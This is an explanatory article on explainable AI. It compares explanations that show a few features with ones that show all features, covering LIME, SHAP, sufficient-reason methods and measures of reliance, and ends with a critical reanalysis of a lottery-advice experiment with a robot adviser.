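# Showing users some or all of the features behind an AI recommendation: effects on reliance and understanding

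## What does it mean to explain advice by some of its features, or by all of them?

A decision support system is software that recommends a choice and leaves the decision to the person using it. Doctors, loan officers and private investors use such systems, many of which now give reasons for their recommendations. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that designs these reasons and tests them on people. Much of its work concerns features, which are the inputs a model or scoring rule uses, such as a loan applicant's income or a person's answer to one item in a questionnaire. A designer who explains a recommendation by its features must decide whether to show the user a few of them or all of them.

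### Ten answers and one piece of advice

Suppose a woman has to choose how much risk to take with a sum of money, on a scale from 0 (safest) to 10 (riskiest). The system asks her ten questions about things such as her gender, health, political orientation, money worries and willingness to take risks at work. It gives one point for each answer that earlier research links to a greater willingness to take risks, and none for each answer linked to caution. It then recommends the level equal to her total. Six of her answers are linked to risk and four to caution, so it recommends level 6.

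Working systems come close to this. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) used ten questions and gave a point for each answer on the riskier side of a median from published studies. *Humans in XAI* (Lammert, Richter and colleagues, 2024) used a similar rule in a lottery experiment, where each of eleven answers added or subtracted a point.

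An attribution is a number or direction that shows how a feature pushed a particular output up or down from a starting point. If half of all people fall on each side of every dividing line, a person about whom the system knows nothing has an expected score of 5, half a point per question. Each answer that earns a point then pushes the score up by 0.5, and each answer that earns none pushes it down by 0.5. For the woman in the example, 5 + (6 × 0.5) − (4 × 0.5) = 6. Her six answers that earned a point are risk-seeking features, and the four that earned none are risk-averse features. Because the label depends on the answer, political orientation can be a risk-averse feature for her and a risk-seeking one for her neighbour. All ten attributions here are the same size, but in most models the sizes differ, and an explanation may then give sizes as well as directions.

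A guided explanation presents a few selected features, usually in sentences. It might include a user's risk-taking at work and her lack of worry about money, which both point towards risk, and her political views, which point towards caution. Lammert and colleagues used three such statements, including "You are more likely to take risks at work". A transparent explanation presents every feature and the direction or size of its effect. In Richter and colleagues' system, a virtual robot went through all the answers one by one, while red arrows on the screen marked those that lowered the risk estimate and blue arrows marked those that raised it.

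There is only one full list of the ten features, but there are 120 ways to pick three of them. Twenty of those selections contain only risk-seeking features and four contain only risk-averse ones, even though the score and the advice stay the same. What the user learns from a partial explanation therefore depends a good deal on the designer's rule for selecting features.

### A small model is not a small explanation

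If the system had asked only three questions, a guided explanation with three features would be identical to a transparent one, and it would leave out nothing that affected the advice. With ten questions, a three-feature explanation leaves out seven answers that also affected the score. A user who happens to see three risk-seeking features may then assume that all the evidence pointed the same way. She cannot tell from the guided explanation alone whether other answers affected the advice.

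A display can also be kept short by summarising all the features. For example, "Six of your ten answers point towards risk and four towards caution" covers the whole calculation in one line. This gives the correct balance, which a selection of three answers may not, but it doesn't show the user which answers counted in which direction.

| What the user gets | Features in the model | Features she can identify | What stays hidden |
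|---|---|---|---|
| Any full explanation of a three-question model | 3 | 3 | Nothing in the calculation |
| Guided explanation of the ten-question model | 10 | 3 | Seven features and the overall balance |
| Compressed display of the ten-question model | 10 | None individually | The direction of each feature |
| Transparent explanation of the ten-question model | 10 | 10 | Nothing in the calculation |

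Experiments can vary how many features a model uses separately from how much of the model people see. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were therefore seeing all of a small model, which differs from seeing two of the features in an eight-feature model. Their results apply to guided explanations, which are partial, only if we assume that people treat a partial explanation as they would a complete one.

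### Reliance, trust, understanding and retention

Reliance is how far the user's decision follows the advice, which can be observed directly. Trust is the user's attitude towards the system, which researchers measure by questionnaire. A user can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is his best option. Another customer may trust the adviser but turn down a particular tip. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Researchers use the terms loosely, however. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple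 averaging strategy*, measure trust by how far a person's estimate moves towards a machine's recommendation, which is reliance by the definitions above.

Understanding means being able to say how features affect the output, or to predict the output. Retention is narrower and means being able to recall which features were in the explanation. Richter and colleagues tested both. Participants first named aloud the features they remembered. They then saw the features one at a time and moved each to the left of the screen if it had lowered their risk estimate, or to the right if it had raised it. Someone may remember that gender was in the explanation but not whether it raised or lowered the estimate. People also sometimes fail to name a feature but answer correctly about it when the word on the screen prompts them.

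Such tests need careful scoring. If users choose between two directions for each feature, guessing gets about five out of ten right. Recall scores also depend on which features the researcher counts. A user who recalls all three features of a guided explanation has remembered everything she was shown, but only three of the ten features that determined her advice. Compared with a user who was shown all ten and recalls five, she does better if the score is the share of the explanation's features recalled, and worse if it is the share of the model's features.

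Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants to estimate the model's output for an apartment before they saw that output. A small gap between the two counted as good understanding. An equivalent test in the risk example would give the woman another person's ten answers and ask her to work out the score. Asking her whether the explanation was clear could not replace either test. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation on reliance, warns that some explanations may create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel that they understand a system better than they do.

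### Two measures of reliance

The simpler measure compares where the user ends up with what the system recommended:

distance from advice = |final choice − advice|

If the woman is advised to take level 6 and settles on level 5, the distance is |5 − 6| = 1. A distance of zero means that she adopted the advice exactly. The measure does not include her initial choice, so someone who chose level 5 before seeing the advice and stayed there also has a distance of 1, even though the advice did not change that person's choice.

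The second measure takes the first choice into account:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

Suppose she first chose level 2, then saw advice of 6 and moved to 5. The weight is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, so she closed three quarters of the gap. A weight of 0 means she kept her first choice, and 1 means she adopted the advice. Moving away from the advice, from 2 to 1, gives −0.25, and overshooting it to 7 gives 1.25. When the first choice already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out of their averages.

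Averages of this measure can mislead. In an experiment on pension portfolios, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a mean weight of 0.51 among the investors who revised their choice. Counting the 77 who changed nothing as zeros lowers the mean to 0.41. Love and colleagues repeat an older warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that a mean of 0.3 can come from a person who always moves 30% of the way, or from one who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. Lammert and colleagues avoided the measure because an average can hide reactance, the tendency of some people to move in the opposite direction to the advice.

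In a yes-or-no decision, a user can't move partway toward the system's answer, so researchers measure reliance by counting answers. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes the two usual measures: how often the user's answer agrees with the system's, and how often a user who disagreed at first switches to the system's answer.

### When more reliance is better

Neither formula accounts for the quality of the advice. If the level of risk that suits the woman is 3, her first choice of 2 was one step off. Following the advice to level 6 gives her a distance from advice of 0 and a weight of advice of 1, but leaves her three steps off. If level 7 suited her instead, the same move would take her from five steps off to one. More reliance is an improvement only when the advice is better than what the user would have chosen without it.

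Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Under a common definition cited by Fok and Weld (2023) in *In Search of Verifiability*, appropriate reliance means agreeing with the system when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues use an example to show that how often a user follows advice does not determine whether her reliance is appropriate. A system advises on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right on seven. A user who always follows it gets seven right, and one who always overrides it gets three. A user who follows it seven times may get all ten right by overriding exactly the three errors, or only four right by accepting all three errors and overriding three correct recommendations.

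People cannot always tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a system's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow its advice if it performs better than the person on average, and never if it performs worse. An explanation can improve on that policy only when the errors show some sign that a user could notice.

To see whether users tell correct advice from incorrect advice, researchers usually need to record each user's choice before showing the advice. A user who agrees with correct advice may have recognised its merit or may already have held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance when the first choice matches the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at disagreements. They measure how often users switched when they were wrong and the system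 was right, and how often users kept their choice when they were right and the system was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used this approach, while another ten judged only whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. People may cling to a first choice once they have recorded it, and Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions involve no such separate step.

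Advice about risk is also hard to evaluate because there is no known correct answer to check it against. The right level depends on the woman's own tolerance for risk, which the score estimates from ten answers. If she moves to level 6, the advice has persuaded her, but it has helped her only if those ten answers are a better guide to her preferences than her own first choice was.

### Checking or overload

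Showing every feature lets the user check the advice. With all ten in view, the woman can redo the sum, notice an answer that the system recorded wrongly, or object to a feature. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (Schütze, Richter and Wrede, 2025) gives the example of a system that may class a woman as less inclined to take risks because of outdated data, and proposes that it should then offer her a result that leaves gender out. If gender was one of her four risk-averse features, the other nine give six points out of nine, or about 6.7 on the ten-point scale instead of 6. If a guided explanation had left out gender, she would not have known to object to it. Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help only so far as they let people verify the advice. Even the full list doesn't let her check everything, because it shows the arithmetic but not the research that links each answer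 to a taste for risk.

The opposing expectation is that people cannot use so much information. Lammert and colleagues argue that users struggle to make an informed decision from the 10 to 20 features that feature-based explanations typically present, so they expected guided explanations to produce more reliance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a user busy with a model's details may also fail to notice that a case is unusual, and so accept a prediction she would otherwise have corrected. Overload could therefore lead users either to set advice aside or to follow it when they should not. If reliance drops under full transparency, users may have read the list and found a fault in it, or they may have stopped reading. Telling these apart requires both a test of what users understood and some standard for judging the advice itself.

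## How are the features in a guided explanation chosen, and what is lost?

A common rule for choosing the features in a guided explanation is to show those with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative. This rule cannot be used to choose among the ten features of the woman in the earlier example, because their attributions are all the same size. For any model more complicated than a sum of points, the rule also requires a method of calculating the attributions.

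### The largest attributions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which works without any knowledge of how the model operates inside. To explain one output, the software makes many altered copies of the case by removing features at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original case count most. The designer sets a limit, K, on the number of features in that sum. A statistical procedure called Lasso picks the K features, and an ordinary regression sets their weights, which serve as the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

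L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f on copies near the case, π sets how much each copy counts, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, which becomes infinite if g uses more than K features.

LIME is therefore designed to imitate the model near the case as closely as K features allow. It fails when the model does not behave like a weighted sum even near the case, because no set of K weights then fits well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how good the fit is and showing users the estimate. They kept K constant and left open how many features a user can handle.

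Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also pointed out that LIME's usual settings don't guarantee that the attributions add up to the model's output. Their method, SHAP, does guarantee this. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the average output, or baseline, reveals the person's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

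Suppose a score gives 2 points to people who both take risks at work and have no money worries, and nothing to anyone else. If half of all people fit each description, independently, then a quarter of them earn the 2 points and the baseline is 0.5. For someone who fits both descriptions, the first fact revealed raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, and the second raises it from 1 to 2. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each receives (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Together they make up the whole difference between the score of 2 and the baseline of 0.5. The same holds for any model:

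sum of Shapley attributions = output − baseline

When the model is a weighted sum and its features are independent, the calculation simplifies to weight × (the person's value − the average value). If an answer earns one point and half of all people give it, its attribution is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, as in the ten-question score. If 90% of people give it, its attribution falls to 0.1, although it still earns one point. The top three may therefore be her most unusual answers rather than the ones with the most weight in the model. Comparing her with a different population can also change the top three.

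Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices of this kind, which users rarely see. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two designers could therefore show different features as the three most important behind the same recommendation.

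### When the top three point the wrong way

Even with attributions that everyone accepts, the largest few can misrepresent the result. Suppose another ten-feature model recommends a level of risk on the same scale, with a baseline of 5, and has these attributions for one man:

+1.5, +1.2, +1.0, −0.8, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.4

The features' contributions add up to −0.5, so the model recommends 4.5, slightly less risk than the baseline. The three largest contributions all raise the recommendation. A guided explanation built on them would give the man three reasons to take more risk than average, even though the model recommends taking less.

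It helps to measure how much of the calculation he sees. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines a feature's fractional contribution as the absolute size of its attribution divided by the absolute sizes of all the attributions added together. Summing these fractions over the features on display gives their coverage:

coverage = sum of |attributions shown| / sum of |all attributions|

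For the man, this is (1.5 + 1.2 + 1.0) / 7.9 = 3.7 / 7.9, or 47%. He sees almost half of the model's total push but none of the downward push. Showing more features in order of size raises the coverage quickly but corrects the direction only near the end.

| Features shown, largest first | Coverage | Sum of those shown | Sum of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | +3.7 | −4.2 |
| 5 | 67% | +2.1 | −2.6 |
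| 8 | 90% | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 9 | 95% | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 100% | −0.5 | 0 |

The eight features the man sees cover 90% of the total, but they still add up to higher risk. Coverage settles the direction only when all the features shown point the same way and cover more than half of the total, because the rest then cannot outweigh them. The man's top three fall just short of meeting that condition.

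Another approach is to show both features that counted for a decision and features that counted against it. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) distinguish these two-sided rankings from one-sided rankings, which list only features that contributed to the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a two-sided display for a diagnosis of flu, in which sneezing and a headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

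A one-sided ranking of three features for the man would show −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7. These agree with the advice, but they cover only 29% of the total and leave out the three strongest features in the model. A two-sided display with the two largest from each side covers 54% but adds up to +1.1, which is the wrong direction. Taking three from each side raises coverage to 76% but moves the sum further from the true one, to +1.4. The two-sided rule ensures that the user sees some opposing evidence, but not how much there is. The man's seven small downward features outweigh the three large upward ones only because there are more of them, and a display with equal numbers from each side hides that difference.

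A line for everything off the screen repairs the arithmetic:

5 (baseline) + 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 4.2 (all other features) = 4.5

The man can now see that the features he has not been shown outweigh the three he has. SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a chart of how each feature moves the output away from the baseline, already does something similar. It has ten rows by default, and when a model has more features than that, SHAP groups those with the smallest effects into a single row at the bottom.

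The extra line gives only a net figure, though, so large effects can cancel out within it. If the woman with ten equal attributions sees three of her six risk-seeking features, her other seven add up to −0.5, because three push her score up and four push it down. Those seven features make up 70% of the total attribution by absolute size, but their net figure looks like a minor correction. Two lines would be more informative, one showing +1.5 for the remaining features that raise her score and the other −2.0 for those that lower it. Whether there are one or two extra lines, the attributions must add up to the model's output. A LIME explanation limited to K features has no weights for the others, so any gap between its total and the model's output combines the effect of the missing features with errors of fit.

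### Features that are enough to produce the output

A person refused a loan may care less about the size of each feature's effect than about which facts were enough to get her refused. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who asks for an explanation that holds with 95% probability. The bank would name a few features of her application, chosen so that 95% of applicants who share them would also be refused.

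In general, the designer fixes the values of some set of features S, lets all the others vary as they do in the population, and checks how often the output stays the same. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls S a δ-sufficient reason if

Pr(same output, given the person's values for S) ≥ δ

and the selection rule is to find the smallest such set. The rule optimises brevity for a given level of confidence.

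The woman's ten answers can serve as an example. Suppose the system puts everyone with 6 points or more in a risk-seeking class, and each answer we don't fix has a 50% chance of earning a point. With no answers fixed, the chance of landing in that class is 38%. Fixing three of her risk-seeking answers raises it to 77%, four to 89%, five to 97%, and all six to 100%. A designer who wants 95% confidence would therefore show five features, all of them risk-seeking. Adding a risk-averse feature, such as her political views, to the first three lowers the chance from 77% to 66%.

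Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this holds for all models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, provided that the unfixed features are equally likely to take either of two values. The designer finds the smallest set by ranking features by how strongly they support the output and taking them from the top. Opposing features are at the bottom of that ranking, and the output is certain before the designer reaches them, so the four reasons for thinking the woman cautious would never appear.

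She also would not learn how close her case was. A man who scored 10 out of 10 could receive the same five features and the same 97%. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, object to the measure because it treats a case just over the threshold like one far above it. They propose instead choosing the K features that give the highest expected output. For the woman, this method also selects only risk-seeking answers. Five of them give an expected score of 5 + (5 × 0.5) = 7.5, well above the 6 she scored, so the explanation would make the model's recommendation look better supported than it is.

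Small changes in the required confidence can also greatly change how many features an explanation needs. Subercaseaux and colleagues built a model with 1,000 features in which one feature alone is enough to keep the output the same with a probability above 99.9999%, but certainty requires 251. The effect was smaller in real data. In a model of people's incomes with 11 features, Wang and colleagues found that explanations needed 4.3 features on average for certainty and about two for 95% confidence.

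These percentages depend on assumptions about how the other features vary. People who take risks at work probably take them elsewhere too, so the coin-flip figures for the woman would not hold in a real population. Wang and colleagues tested Anchors, a well-known program that builds such sets from artificially altered cases, on images of handwritten threes and fives. The sets were supposed to keep the output the same 95% of the time, but under a model of how real images vary, they did so 66% of the time. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) adds that Anchors does not limit the number of features in a set. It keeps adding features until it reaches the target, which it can always do by including all of them.

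Several sets of features may also be equally good. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a review in which either "Tastes" and "good" or "Tastes" and "refreshing" are enough to produce the model's rating. Many programs return only one set, so a user shown "Tastes" and "good" may wrongly conclude that the rating depended on "good". Shapley attributions would divide the credit among all three words. As *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues, the two approaches define a correct explanation differently, even for trivial models, so a designer can't choose between them by checking which is more accurate.

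### Features that people consider relevant

The rules so far depend only on the model and population data. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also use people's judgments of what is relevant. They argue that human explainers rarely give every cause and instead pick the ones that serve the listener, and they built a system that does this for film reviews. A model classified each review as favourable or unfavourable, and LIME supplied the ten words with the largest attributions. People marked which words mattered in ten sample reviews, and the researchers used these answers to train a second, much simpler model to predict which words a person would consider relevant in a new review. The display then greyed out any of LIME's ten words that the second model did not predict to be relevant.

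This rule selects the features that best match people's own view of the task. It works badly when the model has learned something that people would never think of, which is often what a user most needs to know. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that distinguished messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME showed that the model relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A reader asked to mark relevant words would skip all three, and a display that left them out would hide the evidence that the model was unsound.

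Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a more selective explanation can be less faithful to the model. As a compromise, they grey words out instead of deleting them, so the user can still see that the model used them. They also propose selecting features differently for users with other goals. An engineer looking for faults should see the features that people find surprising, and a rejected loan applicant should see the ones she can change. The same recommendation could therefore have three guided explanations with no features in common.

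The quality of the selection also depends on how the designer asks people which words matter. People who listed important words unprompted supplied 11 different words on average, and the ten most common were all favourable, such as "masterpiece" and "amazing". The resulting displays often greyed out "best" and "like" as irrelevant. People who approved or rejected words that LIME had highlighted endorsed 52 on average, including "annoying" and "worst". But they also tended to reject words that pointed against the review's overall verdict, even when the colour marked those words as opposing evidence. A system that applied these judgements without correction would drop opposing features, much as the search for the smallest sufficient set does.

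### Does it matter who chose the features?

People may also care who selected the features. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) tested this in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, although the features in their experiment were selected for the model to use, not for an explanation to show. Their 216 participants judged whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether home teams had won football matches, with 20 cases of each. Every case came with twelve facts, and the screen highlighted the six that the model used. The model and its six features were the same for everyone, and the experiment varied only who was said to have selected those features: an algorithm, an expert in the field, or both together.

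Half of the participants could choose the method for each subject. They picked the combination 48% of the time, the expert 32% and the algorithm 20%. The other half received a method at random. Everyone answered first and saw the model's answer only when it differed from their own, which happened 2,669 times.

Participants switched to the model's answer in 45% of these disagreements. Neither the stated method nor the chance to choose it made a statistically significant difference, so people's expressed preferences did not carry over into how much they relied on the model. A moderate effect is still possible, since the estimated log-odds of switching were 0.24 lower with the algorithm than with the expert, with a standard error of 0.20. Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that the label may have been too weak a cue, because participants could look at the six features and judge for themselves whether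 they made sense.

The subject of the task mattered far more. Participants switched to the model's answer in 54% of the medical disagreements and 38% of the football ones, even though the model was right less often in the medical disagreements (53%) than in the football ones (69%).

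## What happened when people choosing lotteries saw three features or all of them?

*Humans in XAI*, the lottery experiment by Lammert, Richter and colleagues, directly compares a guided explanation, which showed three features, with a transparent one, which showed all eleven. It concludes that people relied more on the advice when they saw three features, but its results support a weaker claim. Nearly the same share of people followed the advice in both groups, and the rest of the evidence is about how close people's final choices were to the advice.

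Lammert and colleagues ran the experiment online in December 2022 and January 2023. They recruited German and English native speakers in Europe and North America through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded 13 people who had misunderstood the task, which left 742 participants, half of them women, with an average age of 34. Each participant filled in a questionnaire, made a choice about lotteries, received advice from a virtual robot head called Floka, and then chose again. The final choice determined part of their pay, which averaged 7.30 euros for about 13 minutes.

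### The lottery task

Holt and Laury designed the task to measure how strongly people dislike risk (*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, 2002). It lists ten choices between a safer lottery, A, and a riskier one, B. Lottery A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and lottery B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. These amounts stay the same throughout, while the chance of winning the higher amount rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

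| Decision | Chance of the higher amount | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | A |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | B |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | B |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | B |

A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, takes A in the first four decisions and switches to B at the fifth, where B's average payoff becomes higher. In the fourth decision, A pays (0.4 × 2.00) + (0.6 × 1.60) = $1.76 on average, and B pays (0.4 × 3.85) + (0.6 × 0.10) = $1.60.

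People who dislike risk switch from A to B later. If a person's satisfaction grows with the square root of her winnings, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, she chooses A six times before switching. Even the most cautious person should choose B in the tenth decision, where it pays $3.85 for certain. In Holt and Laury's low-stakes rounds, about two thirds of the subjects chose A more than four times. 26% chose it exactly four times, as a risk-neutral person would, and 8% chose it fewer than four times.

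Lammert and colleagues showed the lotteries as urns filled with coloured balls and asked participants to mark the lottery at which they would switch to the riskier side. Each participant's choice was the number of that lottery. Lower numbers mean more risk, the reverse of the 0-to-10 scale in the example of the woman with ten answers. A random draw then decided the winnings, which ranged from 0.10 to 3.85 euros.

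Small departures from the best choice cost very little in this task. If each of the ten lotteries is equally likely to count, a risk-neutral person who switches at lottery 6 instead of lottery 5 loses less than two cents on average. Switching at lottery 7 costs her about seven cents. Participants near their best choice therefore had little financial reason to think hard about moving by one more lottery.

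### From questionnaire answers to advice

Floka based its advice on participants' answers to eleven questions from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. Lammert and colleagues chose questions that earlier research had found to predict risk-taking. An answer above the survey's median added a point to the participant's score if that research linked high answers to risk-taking, and subtracted a point if it linked them to caution. The total determined the lottery at which Floka advised the participant to switch. Participants also answered 20 questions about their current emotions, but these answers did not affect the advice.

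Every question could move the score by one point, so any three of the eleven features cover 27% of the total attribution.

Suppose a man first switches at lottery 8 and Floka recommends lottery 6. Lammert and colleagues counted him as taking the advice if he moved in its direction, whether to 7, to 6, or past it to 5 or lower. They counted staying at 8 or moving to 9 or 10 as rejecting the advice, and also took a move to 9 or 10 as a sign of reactance. This yes-or-no measure is loose, since a man who jumped from 8 to 1 would count as taking the advice even though he had gone from two lotteries away from the recommendation to five.

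Eighty participants made a first choice that already matched the advice and kept it. Lammert and colleagues excluded them from the analysis of reliance, which left 662 people.

### Five messages

Every message from Floka began with the recommendation, for example "You should switch at lottery 6 to the right side." Lammert and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups, and the rest of the message differed by group.

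| Group | What followed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Transparent | "I would like to explain to you how I came to this conclusion", with a table of all the answers and their effects |
| Guided | The control group's sentence, then three arguments, such as "you tend to take fewer risks at work" |
| Emotional | A description of the participant's mood and the warning "Your emotions can lead to a biased assessment of your risk" |
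| Authoritarian | "Another decision is not appropriate!" |
| Control | "I have calculated from your personality profile that this matches your risk type." |

The article describes the control group as receiving no explanation, but the message that group saw did give a general reason for the advice. The guided message gave the same reason and added three features, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of those features fairly well.

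The guided explanation followed a rule that depended on the advice:

| Recommended switch | First two arguments |
|---|---|
| Lotteries 1 to 3 | Both risk-seeking |
| Lotteries 4 to 7 | One risk-seeking, one risk-averse |
| Lotteries 8 to 10 | Both risk-averse |

The third argument depended on direction, presumably the direction from the participant's first choice to the advice. The article's wording is unclear, but the message came before the second choice. On this reading, a participant who had been more cautious than her score suggested would see a third argument in favour of risk. The printed example fits this. It advises a switch at lottery 6 and gives good health and optimism as reasons for taking more risk, and caution at work as a reason for taking less.

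Most participants in the guided group probably saw at least one argument for risk and one for caution, though someone with advice at either end of the list could see three arguments for the same side. In Holt and Laury's low-stakes rounds, 81% of people switched between lotteries 4 and 7. If Floka's advice had a similar spread, about four fifths of the guided group saw arguments for both sides.

### How many people followed the advice

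The share of people who took the advice was highest in the guided group and lowest in the control group. The last column of the table combines the published averages for people who took the advice and people who rejected it, weighted by how many people did each.

| Group | Took the advice | Mean distance among takers | Median distance among rejecters | Mean distance, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
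| Guided | 83 of 135 (61%) | 0.88 | 2 | 1.53 |
| Emotional | 80 of 132 (61%) | 1.09 | 2.5 | 1.74 |
| Transparent | 68 of 117 (58%) | 1.24 | 4 | 2.12 |
| Authoritarian | 81 of 140 (58%) | 0.95 | 3 | 1.81 |
| Control | 70 of 138 (51%) | 0.66 | 3 | 1.77 |

The share of people who took the advice was 3.4 percentage points higher in the guided group than in the transparent group. In a chi-square test on these counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 59% of the time (p ≈ 0.59). The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in favour of the transparent explanation to 16 points in favour of the guided one. Lammert and colleagues also found no significant difference on this measure, although they write in their abstract, without qualification, that the guided explanation led to more reliance. An experiment would need about 3,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance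 of detecting a true gap of 3.4 points.

The guided group did better than the control group, by 10.8 points. The article reports a chi-square of 1.42 and p = 0.073 for this comparison, but a chi-square of 1.42 corresponds to p ≈ 0.23. The counts give a chi-square of about 3.2, which matches the printed p-value, so the 1.42 is probably the error. The article calls the difference statistically significant, but two sentences later it says the evidence is insufficient to establish one. Its tables use a significance threshold of 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

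Lammert and colleagues also tested this difference with a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They adjusted for age, gender, education, interest in technology, the first choice, and the gap between that choice and the advice. The guided explanation raised the chance of taking the advice by 11 percentage points over the control message, with a p-value just above 0.05. The transparent explanation raised it by 7 points, which was not significant. The gap between the two explanations was about 4 points, much as it was before the adjustment.

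Other characteristics mattered at least as much. People with an educational degree were 13 to 16 percentage points more likely to take the advice than people without one, and each additional lottery between a person's first choice and the advised one raised the chance by 5 points. The model classified 60% of participants correctly, compared with 58% for guessing that everyone took the advice.

The emotional and authoritarian messages don't differ significantly on any measure of reliance, although Lammert and colleagues had expected the emotional one to do better. A single test across all five groups gives p ≈ 0.40 for the share taking the advice. These data are compatible with a modest benefit from giving three reasons, but they don't show that which of the five messages people saw affected whether they moved towards the advice.

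### How close they came

The case for the guided explanation therefore rests on how close people ended up to the advice. Lammert and colleagues compared these distances separately for people who took the advice and people who rejected it. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the values in two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The guided group ended up closer to the advice than the transparent group, both among people who took it (p = 0.095) and among those who rejected it (p = 0.015).

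The result for takers is significant only at the 10% level. Lammert and colleagues tested their hypothesis on three measures: taking the advice, distance among takers and distance among rejecters. If an explanation had no effect and the three tests were independent, at least one would still give a p-value below 0.10 about 27% of the time. The result for rejecters is harder to dismiss as chance, but it has a different problem.

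An explanation can affect whether a person takes the advice. So although random assignment makes the five groups comparable as wholes, it does not make the people who took the advice in one group comparable with those who took it in another. Suppose three people each start four lotteries away from the advice. Without an explanation, one adopts it exactly and the others stay put, so the average distance from the advice among those who took it is 0. With an explanation, the first person still adopts it exactly, the second moves halfway and the third stays put. The average among those who took it is now 1, which looks worse, although the explanation moved one person closer and nobody further away.

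This may be why the control group appears to do so well among takers. Its mean distance of 0.66 was significantly lower than that of the transparent, emotional and authoritarian groups, and Lammert and colleagues conclude that giving no explanation can outperform several kinds of explanation. They suggest that an explanation prompts people to assess advice more critically. But the control group also had the smallest share of takers, and those takers may have been the people most easily convinced. When takers and rejecters are combined, the control group's apparent advantage over the emotional and authoritarian groups almost disappears, with mean distances from the advice of 1.77, 1.74 and 1.81 lotteries respectively.

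Lammert and colleagues present the comparison among rejecters as a test of reactance, but only one person in the transparent group moved away from the advice. The other 48 rejecters in that group kept their first choice, so they ended as far from the advice as they had been before seeing any explanation. The median of 4 therefore shows how far from the advice these people began, not that the table of features drove them away. By the article's own definition, the transparent group showed very little reactance. This fits earlier work by Sankaran and colleagues, cited in the article, in which full transparency appeared to reduce reactance.

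The explanation could still have affected who was in that group of 48. Perhaps the three sentences persuaded people whose first choice was far from the advice, while the table did not. Or more people in the transparent group may have happened to start far from the advice. The distances among rejecters don't show which of these happened.

Comparing whole groups avoids the problem of splitting people by their response. The guided group's final choices were on average 1.53 lotteries away from the advice, and the transparent group's were 2.12 away. A t-test based on the published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.01. The article does not report this comparison, but it is better evidence for the main claim than either of the split comparisons. The control group falls between the two and does not differ reliably from either.

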